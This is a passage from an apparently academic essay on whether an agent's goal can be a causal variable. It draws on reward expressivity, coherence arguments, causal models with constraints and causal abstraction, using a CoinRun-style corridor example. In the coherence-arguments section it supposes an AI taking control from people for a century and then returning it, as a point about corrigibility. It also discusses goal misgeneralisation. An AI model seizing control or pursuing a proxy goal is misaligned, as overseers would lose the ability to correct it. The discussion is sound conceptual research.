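Even if G is not a node, it might break down into facts about single moments that are nodes. Reinforcement learning usually treats goals this way. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state. The agent maximises its expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If Markov rewards could express every goal, pursuing any goal would amount to accumulating rewards for individual steps.

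Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, investigated whether they can. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and conveys it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function. Alice might think of the task in one of three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the highest expected return while every other policy has less
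- as an ordering of policies from better to worse
- as an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which could express a task like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach a subgoal within twenty".

For each of the three, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward will do.

One of their counterexamples needs only two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. For simplicity, suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Alice wants it to use a different action in each state. Call the policy that takes a_i in s₀ and a_j in s₁ π_ij. The acceptable policies are then π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the unacceptable ones are π₁₁ and π₂₂. Let x_i be the total discounted reward from taking a_i on every visit to s₀, and let y_j be the same for a_j in s₁. The return of each policy is

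V(π_ij) = x_i + y_j,

and therefore

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂ = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂).

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must have it too. Even if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good, Alice can't make both of them better than the unacceptable ones, because the two sums would then differ. A Markov reward scores each action separately, so it can't express the relation Alice wants between two actions. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but the correct one at each step depends on the direction the agent took before.

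Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Another of their counterexamples concerns two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Alice accepts one and rejects the other. No reward can separate them, because they produce the same trajectories. Most designers would not mind, but one who expects the environment to change may care a great deal about what the policy would do in a state it cannot yet reach.

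Skalse and Abate obtain similar results for attitudes to risk. Someone might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference with a concave utility function of the total, so that each additional point is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build this concavity into a new Markov reward when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive constant times the other, plus another constant. No curved function of the return has this form. The proof covers trajectories that a particular environment would rule out, so a suitable reward may exist for one environment. But the designer would need to know that environment in detail to find it, and the reward might encourage different behaviour elsewhere.

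Modal goals have the same weakness. In any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the same ranking of policies as the modal goal. Except in trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment. Abel and colleagues likewise show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer could therefore choose a reward that matches the goal exactly in training but no longer matches it after the environment changes. CoinRun's failure was different, because its reward for touching the coin was still correct when the coin moved.

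How damaging these results are depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is just one policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a Markov reward can always make that policy optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. They prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because learning in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish between policies that fall short of it.

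Richer formats can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares 17 ways of stating an objective, finds orderings of policies that no function assigning a real number to each policy can express. For example, a designer might want the agent to choose action A as often as possible and use the frequency of action B only to break ties. Some goals can therefore order policies without being a numerical quantity of any kind.

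### When a reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The environment only limits which histories can occur and is not part of the goal.

They start with the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on rational preference. An agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not run in circles. Mixing both options with the same third option must not reverse the preference between them. And if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Given these conditions, there is a utility function u(h) over histories whose average ranks the options correctly. A reward for each step then follows at once,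 because the designer can pay the agent for the change in utility that the step produces:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. Over a whole run, these payments add up to the utility of the run. But each one may depend on everything that happened before, so it is not a fact about one moment.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It is equivalent to the requirement that

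u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t placed in front of it, and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. A step can add a fixed amount and scale down the importance of what follows, but it cannot reverse the order of two continuations. The task with two states breaks this condition, because a₂ is the better second action after a₁ and the worse one after a₂. In such cases, a designer can often add memory to the state, which is how *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the role of a reward machine.

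"Finish the level" satisfies the fifth condition. For a step that touches the coin, let r(t) = 1 and γ(t) = 0, so that nothing afterwards counts. For any other step, let r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1. Then u is 1 for every history in which the agent touches the coin and 0 for the rest. CoinRun does almost exactly this when it gives 10 points for the coin and ends the episode. So a property of a whole trajectory can be rewarded step by step without becoming a property of a single step. The scoring program's rewards are events with their own mechanism, and an engineer could set any of them by hand, but doing so would not get the agent to the coin.

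The rewards can also change while the goal stays the same. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence, and the goal it expresses, a preference between policies, to the sentence's meaning. Different rewards can express the same goal, just as different sentences can have the same meaning. For example, a designer might give an agent in the corridor a small bonus for each step towards the coin and an equal penalty for each step away. Nearly every reward would then be different, but stopping at the coin would still be best. If Abel and Ho are right, a goal is not any particular sequence of rewards. A preference between policies is also not a variable that takes a value during a run, so there is nothing in the run for an intervention on the goal to change. They don't claim that their analogy settles what goals are, and they list several formats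 that can express more than a Markov reward, such as temporal logic, which can state that one thing must happen before another.

### Future states and whole histories

Defining a goal as any function of the history would cover the many goals that are about more than a single moment, but it would also make every possible behaviour optimal for some goal. This became clear in a debate over "coherence arguments", which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will make choices that are bad by its own standards.

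Suppose a train passenger pays a pound to move from a window seat to an aisle seat, another to move to a table, and a third to return to the window. If the passenger cares only about where they end up sitting and how much money they have left, they have wasted three pounds. If they enjoy changing seats, they have wasted nothing. Whether the behaviour is rational therefore depends on whether the passenger's preference is about the final state or the whole journey.

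Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, turns this into a general construction. Take any policy π that always chooses the same action after the same history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, otherwise 0.

An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, and no policy can score more. But π was arbitrary, so it could be a policy for twitching on the floor, the example in Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that an agent with any history of behaviour might have a utility function that rates that history above all others. So we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function over histories.

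Restricting preferences to future states avoids the construction, because U refers to actions at the time the agent takes them. In the discussion thread *consequentialism and corrigibility*, one participant defines a preference over future states as one that compares courses of action by the state of the world after they end, especially long after. An agent that cares about the years 3000 and 4000 has preferences of this kind, although it cares about more than one date. "The humans remain in control" is not a preference of this kind, because an AI could take control from people for a century and then give it back, and the final state of the world might be just what they wanted even though they had not remained in control. For the same reason, corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people shut it down or correct it, seems hard to describe as a preference about the distant future alone.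 Another participant replies that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already defined rewards and utilities over histories, so the wider class of goals does not by itself solve the problem.

Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour but argues that it still creates pressure towards goal-directedness, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them more consistent. Others reply to Shah that training selects for good outcomes and would eliminate an agent that spent its effort going in circles. This is plausible for systems whose training rewards results, but it assumes something about which goals training tends to produce, and Shah's point was that consistency alone does not provide that assumption.

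The same difficulty affects explanations of goal misgeneralisation. The agent in the corridor that walks past the coin to the wall perfectly achieves the goal "do whatever this policy does", both in training and afterwards. So does an agent that always stops at cell 7. If such goals are allowed, saying that an agent learned the wrong goal adds nothing to a description of its behaviour. Requiring Markov rewards doesn't solve the problem, because if a policy depends only on the current state, a designer can give a reward of 1 for each action it would take, as in Skalse and Abate's case of a single desired policy. The prior in Langosco and colleagues' definition can exclude goals tailored to a policy only if it gives them very little weight.

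## What does intervening on a goal do if it is added to the causal graph?

A modeller can always add a node to the graph and label it "goal". To see what setting that node would do, suppose a fault has stopped the agent at cell 5 of a 20-cell corridor. The coin and the wall are both at cell 20, as in training. The agent's position F is 5, the coin's position C is 20, and the goal property G ("the agent stopped at the coin") and the proxy property Q ("the agent stopped at the wall") are both 0.

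The goal could be added to the graph in at least four places: downstream of F and C, in a memory that tracks the agent's progress, in a utility node, or upstream of the reward, where it would represent the designers' choice of reward function.

### Downstream of the agent and the coin

Suppose arrows run from F and C to G, with the equation G = 1 if F = C and 0 otherwise. The standard rule for do(G = 1) replaces this equation with G = 1 and leaves the others alone, so nothing in the corridor changes, and the agent is still at cell 5 and the coin at cell 20. G now equals 1, which is supposed to mean "the agent stopped at the coin", even though the agent is fifteen cells away from it.

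Intervening on G would do more if G had an arrow leading out of it. If the modeller makes the reward depend on G, do(G = 1) also sends the learner a reward of 1. During training, such rewards would encourage the agent to stop at cell 5. But this intervention corresponds to a bug in the scoring program. G is then one of the program's internal signals, which an engineer can set, but the designers didn't want the signal for its own sake.

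Alternatively, G can keep its definition under intervention, so that G can be 1 only if the agent and the coin are in the same cell. There are 20 such arrangements. One requires moving only the agent, one requires moving only the coin, and the other 18 require moving both. The reward is 1 in all of them, but Q is 1 only if the agent moves to cell 20, so G is a heterogeneous variable with respect to Q.

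### Models that keep definitions true

In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) formally treat interventions like this. They add a set of permitted combinations of values to an ordinary structural causal model. A variable defined in terms of other variables doesn't need its own equation. After an intervention, a solution must satisfy all the remaining equations and be one of the permitted combinations.

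Beckers and colleagues give an example in which a model includes a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The surroundings fix the Celsius value at 35, the two scales must agree, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. Setting the Celsius value to 40 causes heatstroke. If someone instead sets the Fahrenheit value to 104, the model has no solution, because the equation for Celsius still gives 35, and 35 °C is not 104 °F. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce a second operation, disc(X), which disconnects X from its equation and lets the constraints determine it. If someone sets Fahrenheit to 104 and disconnects Celsius, the Celsius value becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

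The same method works for the corridor, with "G = 1 exactly when F = C" as the constraint:

| Intervention | Solutions | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Set G to 1 | none | – |
| Set G to 1, disconnect F | agent and coin both at cell 20 | 1 |
| Set G to 1, disconnect C | agent and coin both at cell 5 | 0 |
| Set G to 1, disconnect F and C | agent and coin together in any of 20 cells | 1 or 0 |

The last row is an ambiguous intervention in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. Beckers and colleagues get the same result for total cholesterol when they disconnect all its components. If they disconnect only LDL, the other components stay the same and LDL accounts for the whole change in the total.

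Setting G to 0 is harder to specify because failure can take many forms, while success requires one particular relation between the agent's position and the coin's. For example, if the agent has already reached the coin at cell 20 and we decide to move only the agent, we must still choose among 19 cells.

Disconnecting adds little. One of the paper's axioms implies that a statement holds after disconnecting F and setting G to 1 exactly when it holds after setting G to 1 together with each possible value of F. When the coin is at cell 20, only the combination with F = 20 has a solution, so the statement holds trivially in the others. The constraint already makes G equal to 1 when F = 20, so the claim about setting G reduces to a claim about do(F = 20), which doesn't involve the goal. Disconnecting C instead gives a claim about do(C = 5).

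The formalism requires the modeller to choose which variable may change, and there isn't always an obvious default. Another of the paper's examples is a point in a plane, described both by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and by its distance and direction from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), which is 5 units from the origin, and someone sets the horizontal coordinate to 6. If the vertical coordinate stays fixed, the point moves to (6, 4). If the direction stays fixed, it moves to (6, 8). If the distance stays fixed, the intervention is impossible, because no point 5 units from the origin has a horizontal coordinate of 6. The instruction "set the horizontal coordinate to 6" is therefore incomplete, and so is "set the goal to 1".

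### Can success itself be a cause?

Suppose a bell under cell 20 rings when the agent stands there. Did the agent's success cause the bell to ring, or did only its position? Philosophers have long debated similar cases under the heading of causal exclusion, the worry that a high-level property causes nothing if lower-level properties already fully cause the effect.

Their usual example is a decision that causes a movement. The decision supervenes on a brain state, meaning it cannot change unless the brain state does. G supervenes on F and C in the same way. On Woodward's 2003 account, an intervention on the decision must not affect the movement by a route that bypasses the decision, and must be independent of any other cause that acts by such a route. But anything that changes the decision also changes the brain state, which affects the movement directly. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism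 and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, concludes that the 2003 account permits no intervention on the decision, so the decision cannot be a cause. By the same argument, G could not cause anything.

Leaving the brain state out of the model does not help, because the 2003 conditions cover all causes of the movement, including those left out of the model. If the conditions covered only the variables in the model, an experimenter who checks the air pressure before moving a barometer needle would count as intervening properly if the model omitted air pressure. The barometer would then come out as a cause of storms. Baumgartner uses an example with this structure to show that such conditions are too permissive.

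Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed when testing a causal claim. As Baumgartner reconstructs the reply, an intervention on X may also change the variables that X supervenes on or is defined by, even if those variables affect the outcome directly. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a high-level variable changes its lower-level realiser at the same time, and that the realiser is not a confounder. Dong accepts a similar exception for graphs that include both a variable and the facts underlying it.

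Baumgartner agrees with part of this. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, so if it causes heart disease, it does so because they do. The parts cannot confound a test of the total, so they don't need to be held fixed. He doubts that the same reasoning applies to mental properties if, as some philosophers believe, they are distinct from brain states and have causal powers of their own. In that case, no possible intervention could distinguish a graph with an arrow from the decision to the movement from a graph without one, because the decision and the brain state always change together. Preferring the graph with the arrow would then be either an unsupported metaphysical claim or a convention about how to draw graphs.

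G is more like total cholesterol than a decision, because it is defined by the positions of the agent and the coin, and nobody thinks it has causal powers of its own. So on either view, F and C do not confound G. But this gives little support to the claim that the goal is a cause in its own right, since anything G causes is due to where the agent and the coin are.

Even with Woodward's exception, G can appear to cause things it does not cause. *The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard, 2023) gives the example of a court that convicts only if all three judges vote to convict. The first judge becomes nervous after voting to convict, without knowing what the other judges have decided. Intuitively, her vote made her nervous and the verdict did not. But some interventions on the verdict work by changing her vote, which also changes whether she is nervous, so the revised account counts the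 verdict as a cause of her nervousness.

The bell has the same structure. Moving the agent to cell 20 and moving the coin to cell 5 both make G equal to 1, but only moving the agent rings the bell. Because some ways of succeeding ring the bell, the revised account implies that success caused it to ring, although the bell responds only to the agent's position.

One could avoid this result by requiring that every change in a cause make a difference to the effect. Blanchard rejects this as a general requirement because it would rule out ordinary causal claims, such as that firing a gun at someone caused their death, since some people survive being shot. Another proposal keeps high-level variables and their parts in separate models. Blanchard argues that this either leaves wholes without causal influence or again attributes their parts' effects to them, depending on what else the model must include.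 He regards the problem as unsolved. In the corridor, at least, we can easily avoid it by saying that the agent's position rang the bell and leaving G out of the explanation.

### In a memory of what has happened

A goal that depends on the order of events can get a mechanism of its own if the designers give the system a memory. A reward machine does this with a small set of memory states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for paying rewards. Suppose the goal is "pick up the key at cell 3, then reach the coin", and the agent picks up the key automatically when it enters the cell. The memory state m is 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has the key, and 2 once it has reached the coin with the key. At each step the machine updates m by a rule δ:

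m_{t+1} = δ(m_t, s_{t+1}).

The machine pays a reward of 1 when m changes to 2. This reward depends on the past, but designers can turn it into a Markov reward by treating the environment's state s and the memory state m as a single combined state. This is called the product construction. The combined state follows the rule

P(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = δ(m, s′), and 0 otherwise.

The memory updates in response to what happens in the environment but doesn't change how the environment behaves. With 20 cells and three memory states, there are at most 60 combined states, and each contains everything the reward depends on.

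Unlike G, the memory state m is a genuine node, with a mechanism that an engineer could override without contradiction. In the run where the agent has stopped at cell 5, it has already passed the key, so m is 1. If an engineer sets m to 2, the machine gives the reward and its memory records a completed task, but the agent still hasn't reached the coin.

Setting the memory can also change what the agent does. Suppose the agent's policy takes m as an input, and an engineer clears the fault and sets m to 0. The agent may go back to cell 3 for a key it already has. So m causally affects behaviour, but it holds a record of what happened, and that record can be wrong.

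One could instead define m as a summary of the true history, so that it could never be wrong. But then it would have the same problem as G, because setting m to 2 would require a different sequence of positions, and many sequences would do. A goal about a single moment avoids this problem. If the designers want the agent to have the key at the end, no matter how it got it, someone can give the agent the key, but that would not make it true that the agent fetched the key from cell 3.

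### In a utility node

In a causal influence diagram of the corridor, like those of Friedl and colleagues, the length and the positions of the wall and the coin are chance nodes. The agent's stopping position F is a decision node, and an arrow from W to F means that the agent sees the wall before choosing where to stop. The utility node U has arrows from F and C and equals 1 if F = C and 0 otherwise.

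U has the same formula as G, but as a utility node it is a standard for comparing policies as well as a quantity with a value in each run. Each chance node comes with probabilities for its values given its parents, but a decision node doesn't, because the diagram is meant to help work out how the agent will choose. Someone using the diagram looks for a policy π that maximizes expected utility, E_π[U]. The formula for U therefore influences how F depends on W, although no arrow runs from U to F.

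The effect of do(U = 1) depends on whether the agent already has its policy. If it does, the intervention changes only the value of U, just as do(G = 1) changed only a label. If the policy is chosen afterwards by maximising expected utility, the intervention makes E_π[U] equal to 1, the highest possible utility, for every policy. Stopping at the coin, at the wall or at cell 7 would then all be optimal, so the agent would have no reason to pursue the goal.

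Giving the agent a different goal requires replacing the formula for U, for example with "1 if F = W". This changes how U depends on the other variables, rather than setting U to a value. An intervention can make this change only if the model has a variable that stands for the formula.

### Upstream of the reward

*Discovering Agents* (2022) describes models with variables of this sort, called mechanised structural causal models. Each ordinary, "object-level" variable in such a model has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its parents. Intervening on an object-level variable changes its value but not its mechanism, while intervening on a mechanism variable changes how the object-level variable depends on its parents.

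In the corridor, the mechanism variable for the reward can be a reward parameter θ with two values:

- If θ = coin, then R = 1 when F = C and 0 otherwise.
- If θ = wall, then R = 1 when F = W and 0 otherwise.

In repeated runs, R gets a new value each time, while θ keeps the same value throughout training unless someone changes it. An engineer can set θ by editing the scoring program before training starts. This doesn't move the coin or the wall, and no definition links θ to their positions. θ can have only one of its two values at a time, and changing it affects the agent only through its rewards, which are the same for both values as long as the coin is at the wall. Of the four candidates, θ comes closest to meeting the criteria for a variable in the theory of interventions.

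But setting θ doesn't achieve the goal in any particular run. If training is over and the agent has stopped at cell 5, changing θ doesn't move the agent. *Discovering Agents* draws a parallel with games, where it matters whether an intervention comes before or after the players fix their policies. Changing θ before training can influence which policy the agent learns, but changing it afterwards only affects how the scoring program evaluates what the agent does.

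θ also may not represent what the designers want. Suppose they want the agent to reach the coin but write a program that checks for the last cell in the corridor, since the coin has always been there. Then θ is "wall", although the intended goal is the coin. To represent this mistake, the model needs another variable for the designers' intention, with an arrow to θ.

An intervention on the intention is much harder to specify and isolate. Someone could change the intention by persuading the designers, replacing them or giving them a different assignment. Designers who wanted the agent to reach the wall would probably also build different test levels and judge the same behaviour differently, so their intention would affect the project through routes other than θ. If team members disagree about what they want, the intention may not have a single value.

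θ also differs from the intended goal because its values are reward functions. If these can only be Markov rewards, no value of θ represents a goal like Alice's, which is that Bob use a different action in each of two states. CoinRun had neither problem, so its failure was not a case of θ having the wrong value.

### What the available actions can change

Modellers usually draw the graph first and then ask what interventions on it would do. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) proposes starting instead from the actions available to someone who can affect the system. It takes certain actions as elementary and uses them to define which variable causes which. Roughly, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

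This avoids a circularity in the usual definitions. Deciding whether an action intervenes on X alone requires knowing whether it affects other variables directly or only through X, which is already a causal question. For a machine, knowing the wiring may show which variable a knob acts on. Janzing and Garrido Mejia are wary of relying on this, partly because tracing the wires from a knob to a variable may be no easier than tracing the wires between variables. The method also doesn't work for abstract quantities such as gross national product, which have no wiring.

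One of the paper's examples involves quantities linked by definition. The food each rabbit in a hutch eats is the total eaten divided by the number of rabbits. When food is plentiful, adding a rabbit raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetiser raises both, so under the proposed definition the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit and leaves the total unchanged, while providing more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

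In the run with the agent at cell 5 and both the coin and the wall at cell 20, the agent can change only its own position. G and Q both become 1 if it walks to cell 20 and both remain 0 if it stops at any other cell, so the agent cannot make them differ in this corridor.

Suppose someone editing the level can move the coin after the agent has stopped. Putting the coin at cell 5 makes G equal to 1 and leaves Q at 0. Together, the agent's and the editor's actions then satisfy the definition with Q as the cause and G as the effect. If the editor can move the wall but not the coin, putting the wall at cell 5 changes Q without changing G, so G becomes the cause. If the editor can move either the coin or the wall, the definition isn't satisfied in either direction between Q and G.

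It is odd to say that stopping at the wall causes stopping at the coin merely because an editing tool moves coins and not walls. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept similarly odd results for balls in an urn, and argue that abstract causal relations may depend on context in this way. They also consider a simpler policy of treating a device's controls as the only variables one can intervene on and making no causal claims about the quantities inside, but they object that this gives up on understanding how the device works. The objection is weaker for the corridor, where the controls are the positions of the coin, the wall and the agent. Anyone who knows how those behave already understands how the corridor works, and can calculate G and Q without asking whether either causes the other.

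## When does causal abstraction allow a goal as a high-level variable?

The goal property G is whether the agent stopped at the coin. An engineer cannot change G while holding the positions of the agent and the coin fixed, so G cannot be a variable in a model that also contains those positions. This does not rule G out of models that omit them. Similarly, nobody can change the temperature of a gas while holding the motion of every molecule fixed, but temperature can be a variable in a model without molecules. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when such a coarse model agrees with a more detailed one.

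### Two routes to the same answer

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates causal abstraction with a campaign that can air either, both or neither of two advertisements to 99 voters. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, each person's vote and the total number of votes in favour. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, replaces the 99 votes with totals for three groups of 33, and replaces the overall count with a record of which side won. A map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding up votes. A second map, ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the coarse one. In this example, only interventions on the advertisements are permitted, and ω leaves them unchanged.

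There are now two ways to work out what airing the first advertisement would do to the group totals. One is to intervene in the detailed model, find the votes and add them up. The other is to translate the intervention and find the totals directly in the coarse model. If P_i is the distribution over detailed states after intervention i, and P*_j is the distribution over coarse states after intervention j, the two routes agree when

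τ(P_i) = P*_ω(i) for every permitted i,

where τ(P_i) is the distribution that results from drawing a state from P_i and applying τ to it. They agree here because everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way.

This is the central requirement of an exact transformation, which Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They add two conditions on ω. Every permitted intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model. And ω must preserve order, so that if one detailed intervention does everything another does and more, its coarse counterpart does at least everything the other's does. Without the second condition, adding a step to a detailed intervention could give a result whose coarse description contradicts that of the original intervention.

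Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are permitted. If the campaign could also bribe a single voter, it is unclear which intervention on the group totals would correspond to that bribe. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their own examples of exact transformations would all stop being exact if they permitted more interventions.

One of those examples shows when a sum or an average is a legitimate variable. Suppose each unit of X₁ adds 2 to Y₁ and 1 to Y₂, while each unit of X₂ adds 3 to Y₂ and nothing to Y₁. A unit of either X then adds 3 to the sum of the Ys, so the effect of changing the sum of the Xs doesn't depend on which X changes. Total cholesterol fails this test because its parts have opposite effects on heart disease.

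Another example is a property of a whole trajectory. Suppose a quantity x changes at each step according to

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.2y_t + e,

where e is a noise term that stays the same throughout the run. If someone holds y at 5, x settles at (0.2 × 5 + e)/(1 − 0.5), or 2 + 2e. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for a class of linear systems that settle down like this, mapping each variable's entire history to its limit gives an exact transformation. So the fact that "finish the level" is about a whole trajectory does not by itself disqualify it as a variable.

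The example works partly because the permitted interventions hold a variable at one value for all time. If someone kept switching y between 5 and 7, x would not converge to a limit. The example also works because each limit depends on the history of only one variable, while G depends on both the agent's position and the coin's.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. Suppose two unrelated models permit no interventions, and each is certain to be in one particular state. Each is then an exact transformation of the other, because τ can map everything to the one state that occurs in the other model. To rule this out, they define a uniform transformation, which has to work for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions.

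Even a uniform transformation does not guarantee that two models have the same causal structure. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, where the permitted interventions set X₁. In another model, X₁ and X₂ are unconnected, and the permitted interventions set both to the same value. In both models, the two variables are equal after any permitted intervention, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has an arrow from X₁ to X₂. Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to ω, which maps "set X₁" to "set both" even though τ leaves the variables unchanged.

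They solve this by deriving ω from τ. They apply τ to every detailed state compatible with an intervention. If the results are exactly the coarse states in which certain variables have certain values, the coarse intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no coarse counterpart. A coarse model is a τ-abstraction of the detailed one if the two agree under this translation and every coarse state corresponds to at least one detailed state.

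A strong abstraction removes the modeller's choice of which interventions to permit. Every intervention on the coarse model must have a counterpart in the detailed model, and every detailed intervention that has a translation must give the right result. Beckers and Halpern show how demanding this is with an object whose velocity v, height h and mass m determine its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass is compatible with every combination of the two energies, since v and h could be anything, so the translation treats it as no intervention. But in the detailed model v and h keep their values, so changing the mass changes both energies. The energies therefore do not form a strong abstraction, though they do form a τ-abstraction if the only permitted interventions set velocity, height and mass together.

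A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable is computed only from its own cluster of detailed variables. The clusters do not overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to none of them. In the election, for example, each group total depends only on the votes of that group. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice. They also conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive under minor technical conditions.

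### Does stopping at the coin end the level?

None of these papers considers an agent's goals, so applying their definitions to the corridor is an inference, not a published result. Suppose the level ends exactly when the agent stops at the coin. The detailed model contains the length of the corridor, the positions of the wall, the coin and the agent, and whether the level ends. The coarse model contains only G and whether the level ends, and under its equation, the level ends exactly when G is 1. The map τ computes G from the positions of the agent and the coin and does not use the length or the wall, so the clusters do not overlap.

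The agent and the coin can be together in any of the 20 cells, and the level ends in every case. If they are in different cells, it never does. G therefore has a determinate effect on whether the level ends. But this holds only for some of the interventions that someone could make in the corridor:

| Intervention in the detailed model | Result | Counterpart in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| None | G = 1, level ends | none needed |
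| Put the agent and the coin at cell 5 | G = 1, level ends | do(G = 1) |
| Put the agent at cell 5 and the coin at cell 8 | G = 0, level continues | do(G = 0) |
| Move only the wall to cell 10 | G = 1 in half the levels | no suitable counterpart |
| Move only the coin to cell 10 | G = 1 in half the levels | no suitable counterpart |

If an intervention moves only the wall to cell 10, the agent still stops at the wall, but the coin is equally likely to be at cell 10 or cell 20. Intervening on G would give it the same value in every level, and without an intervention G is 1 in every level, so neither matches the result. Moving the wall would not cause this mismatch if the intervention also fixed the positions of the agent and the coin.

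Moving only the wall to cell 5 makes G always 0, because the coin is never at cell 5 in training. Translating this intervention as do(G = 0) does not preserve order. Moving the agent and the coin to cell 5 as well makes G equal 1, and this larger intervention includes moving the wall, but do(G = 1) contradicts do(G = 0). Under Beckers and Halpern's procedure, moving the wall instead counts as no intervention, for the same reason as with the object's mass, which wrongly implies that G stays at 1.

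G therefore counts as a cause of the level's ending in a τ-abstraction that permits only suitable interventions, such as those that set both the agent's position and the coin's. It does not count as one in a strong abstraction, and so not in a constructive one either. The coarse model has to exclude the change that exposed the failure in CoinRun, which was to move the coin and let the agent respond. So although the model correctly describes what ends a level, it cannot describe how the agent fails when the coin moves.

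### Time used, and grouping states by their effects

G is less suitable as a cause of how long the run takes, because do(G = 1) has no determinate effect on the time used. If the agent needs one step for each cell, stopping at the coin takes 5 steps when the coin is at cell 5 and 20 steps when it is at cell 20.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, describe a simulated experiment with the same pattern. The images shown to 100 neurons contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. A vertical bar makes some of the neurons fire in a rhythm and a horizontal bar makes them fire in a single pulse, each with probability 0.8. "Contains a vertical bar" is a well-defined cause of the rhythm. But the probability of a pulse after an image with a vertical bar is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

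In causal feature learning, Chalupka and colleagues construct variables from the data instead of starting with variables and testing them. Two images belong to the same class if every possible neural response is as likely after one as after the other. Two responses belong to the same class if every image makes them equally likely. Each class becomes one value of a coarse variable. Chalupka and colleagues prove that these are the coarsest variables that keep all the information about how images affect responses. In a simulation, their algorithm recovered the correct four classes of image and four classes of response from 10,000 images. It ignored a strong rhythm in other neurons that was unrelated to the images.

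The same method can be applied by hand to the corridor. With 20 cells, there are 400 pairs of positions for the agent and the coin. The two are together in 20 of these pairs and apart in the other 380. If the only outcome of interest is whether the level ends, these are the only two classes, and they match the two values of G. If the outcome is the time used, there are 20 classes, one for each cell where the agent might stop, and the coin's position is irrelevant. If both outcomes matter, there are 40 classes, because each of the agent's 20 positions divides into cases with and without the coin. So G is the right variable when only whether the level ends matters, but it is too coarse when the time used matters too.

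Chalupka and colleagues also show how to run fewer experiments. Classes formed from observational data alone may be finer than the causal classes, but they are coarser only in very special cases. Researchers can therefore start with the observational classes, run an experiment on one member of each, and merge the classes that have the same effects. The training data from the corridor are too limited for this procedure. Only two of the 400 pairs occur, with the agent and the coin both at cell 10 or both at cell 20, and the level ends in both cases.

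### Approximate abstractions

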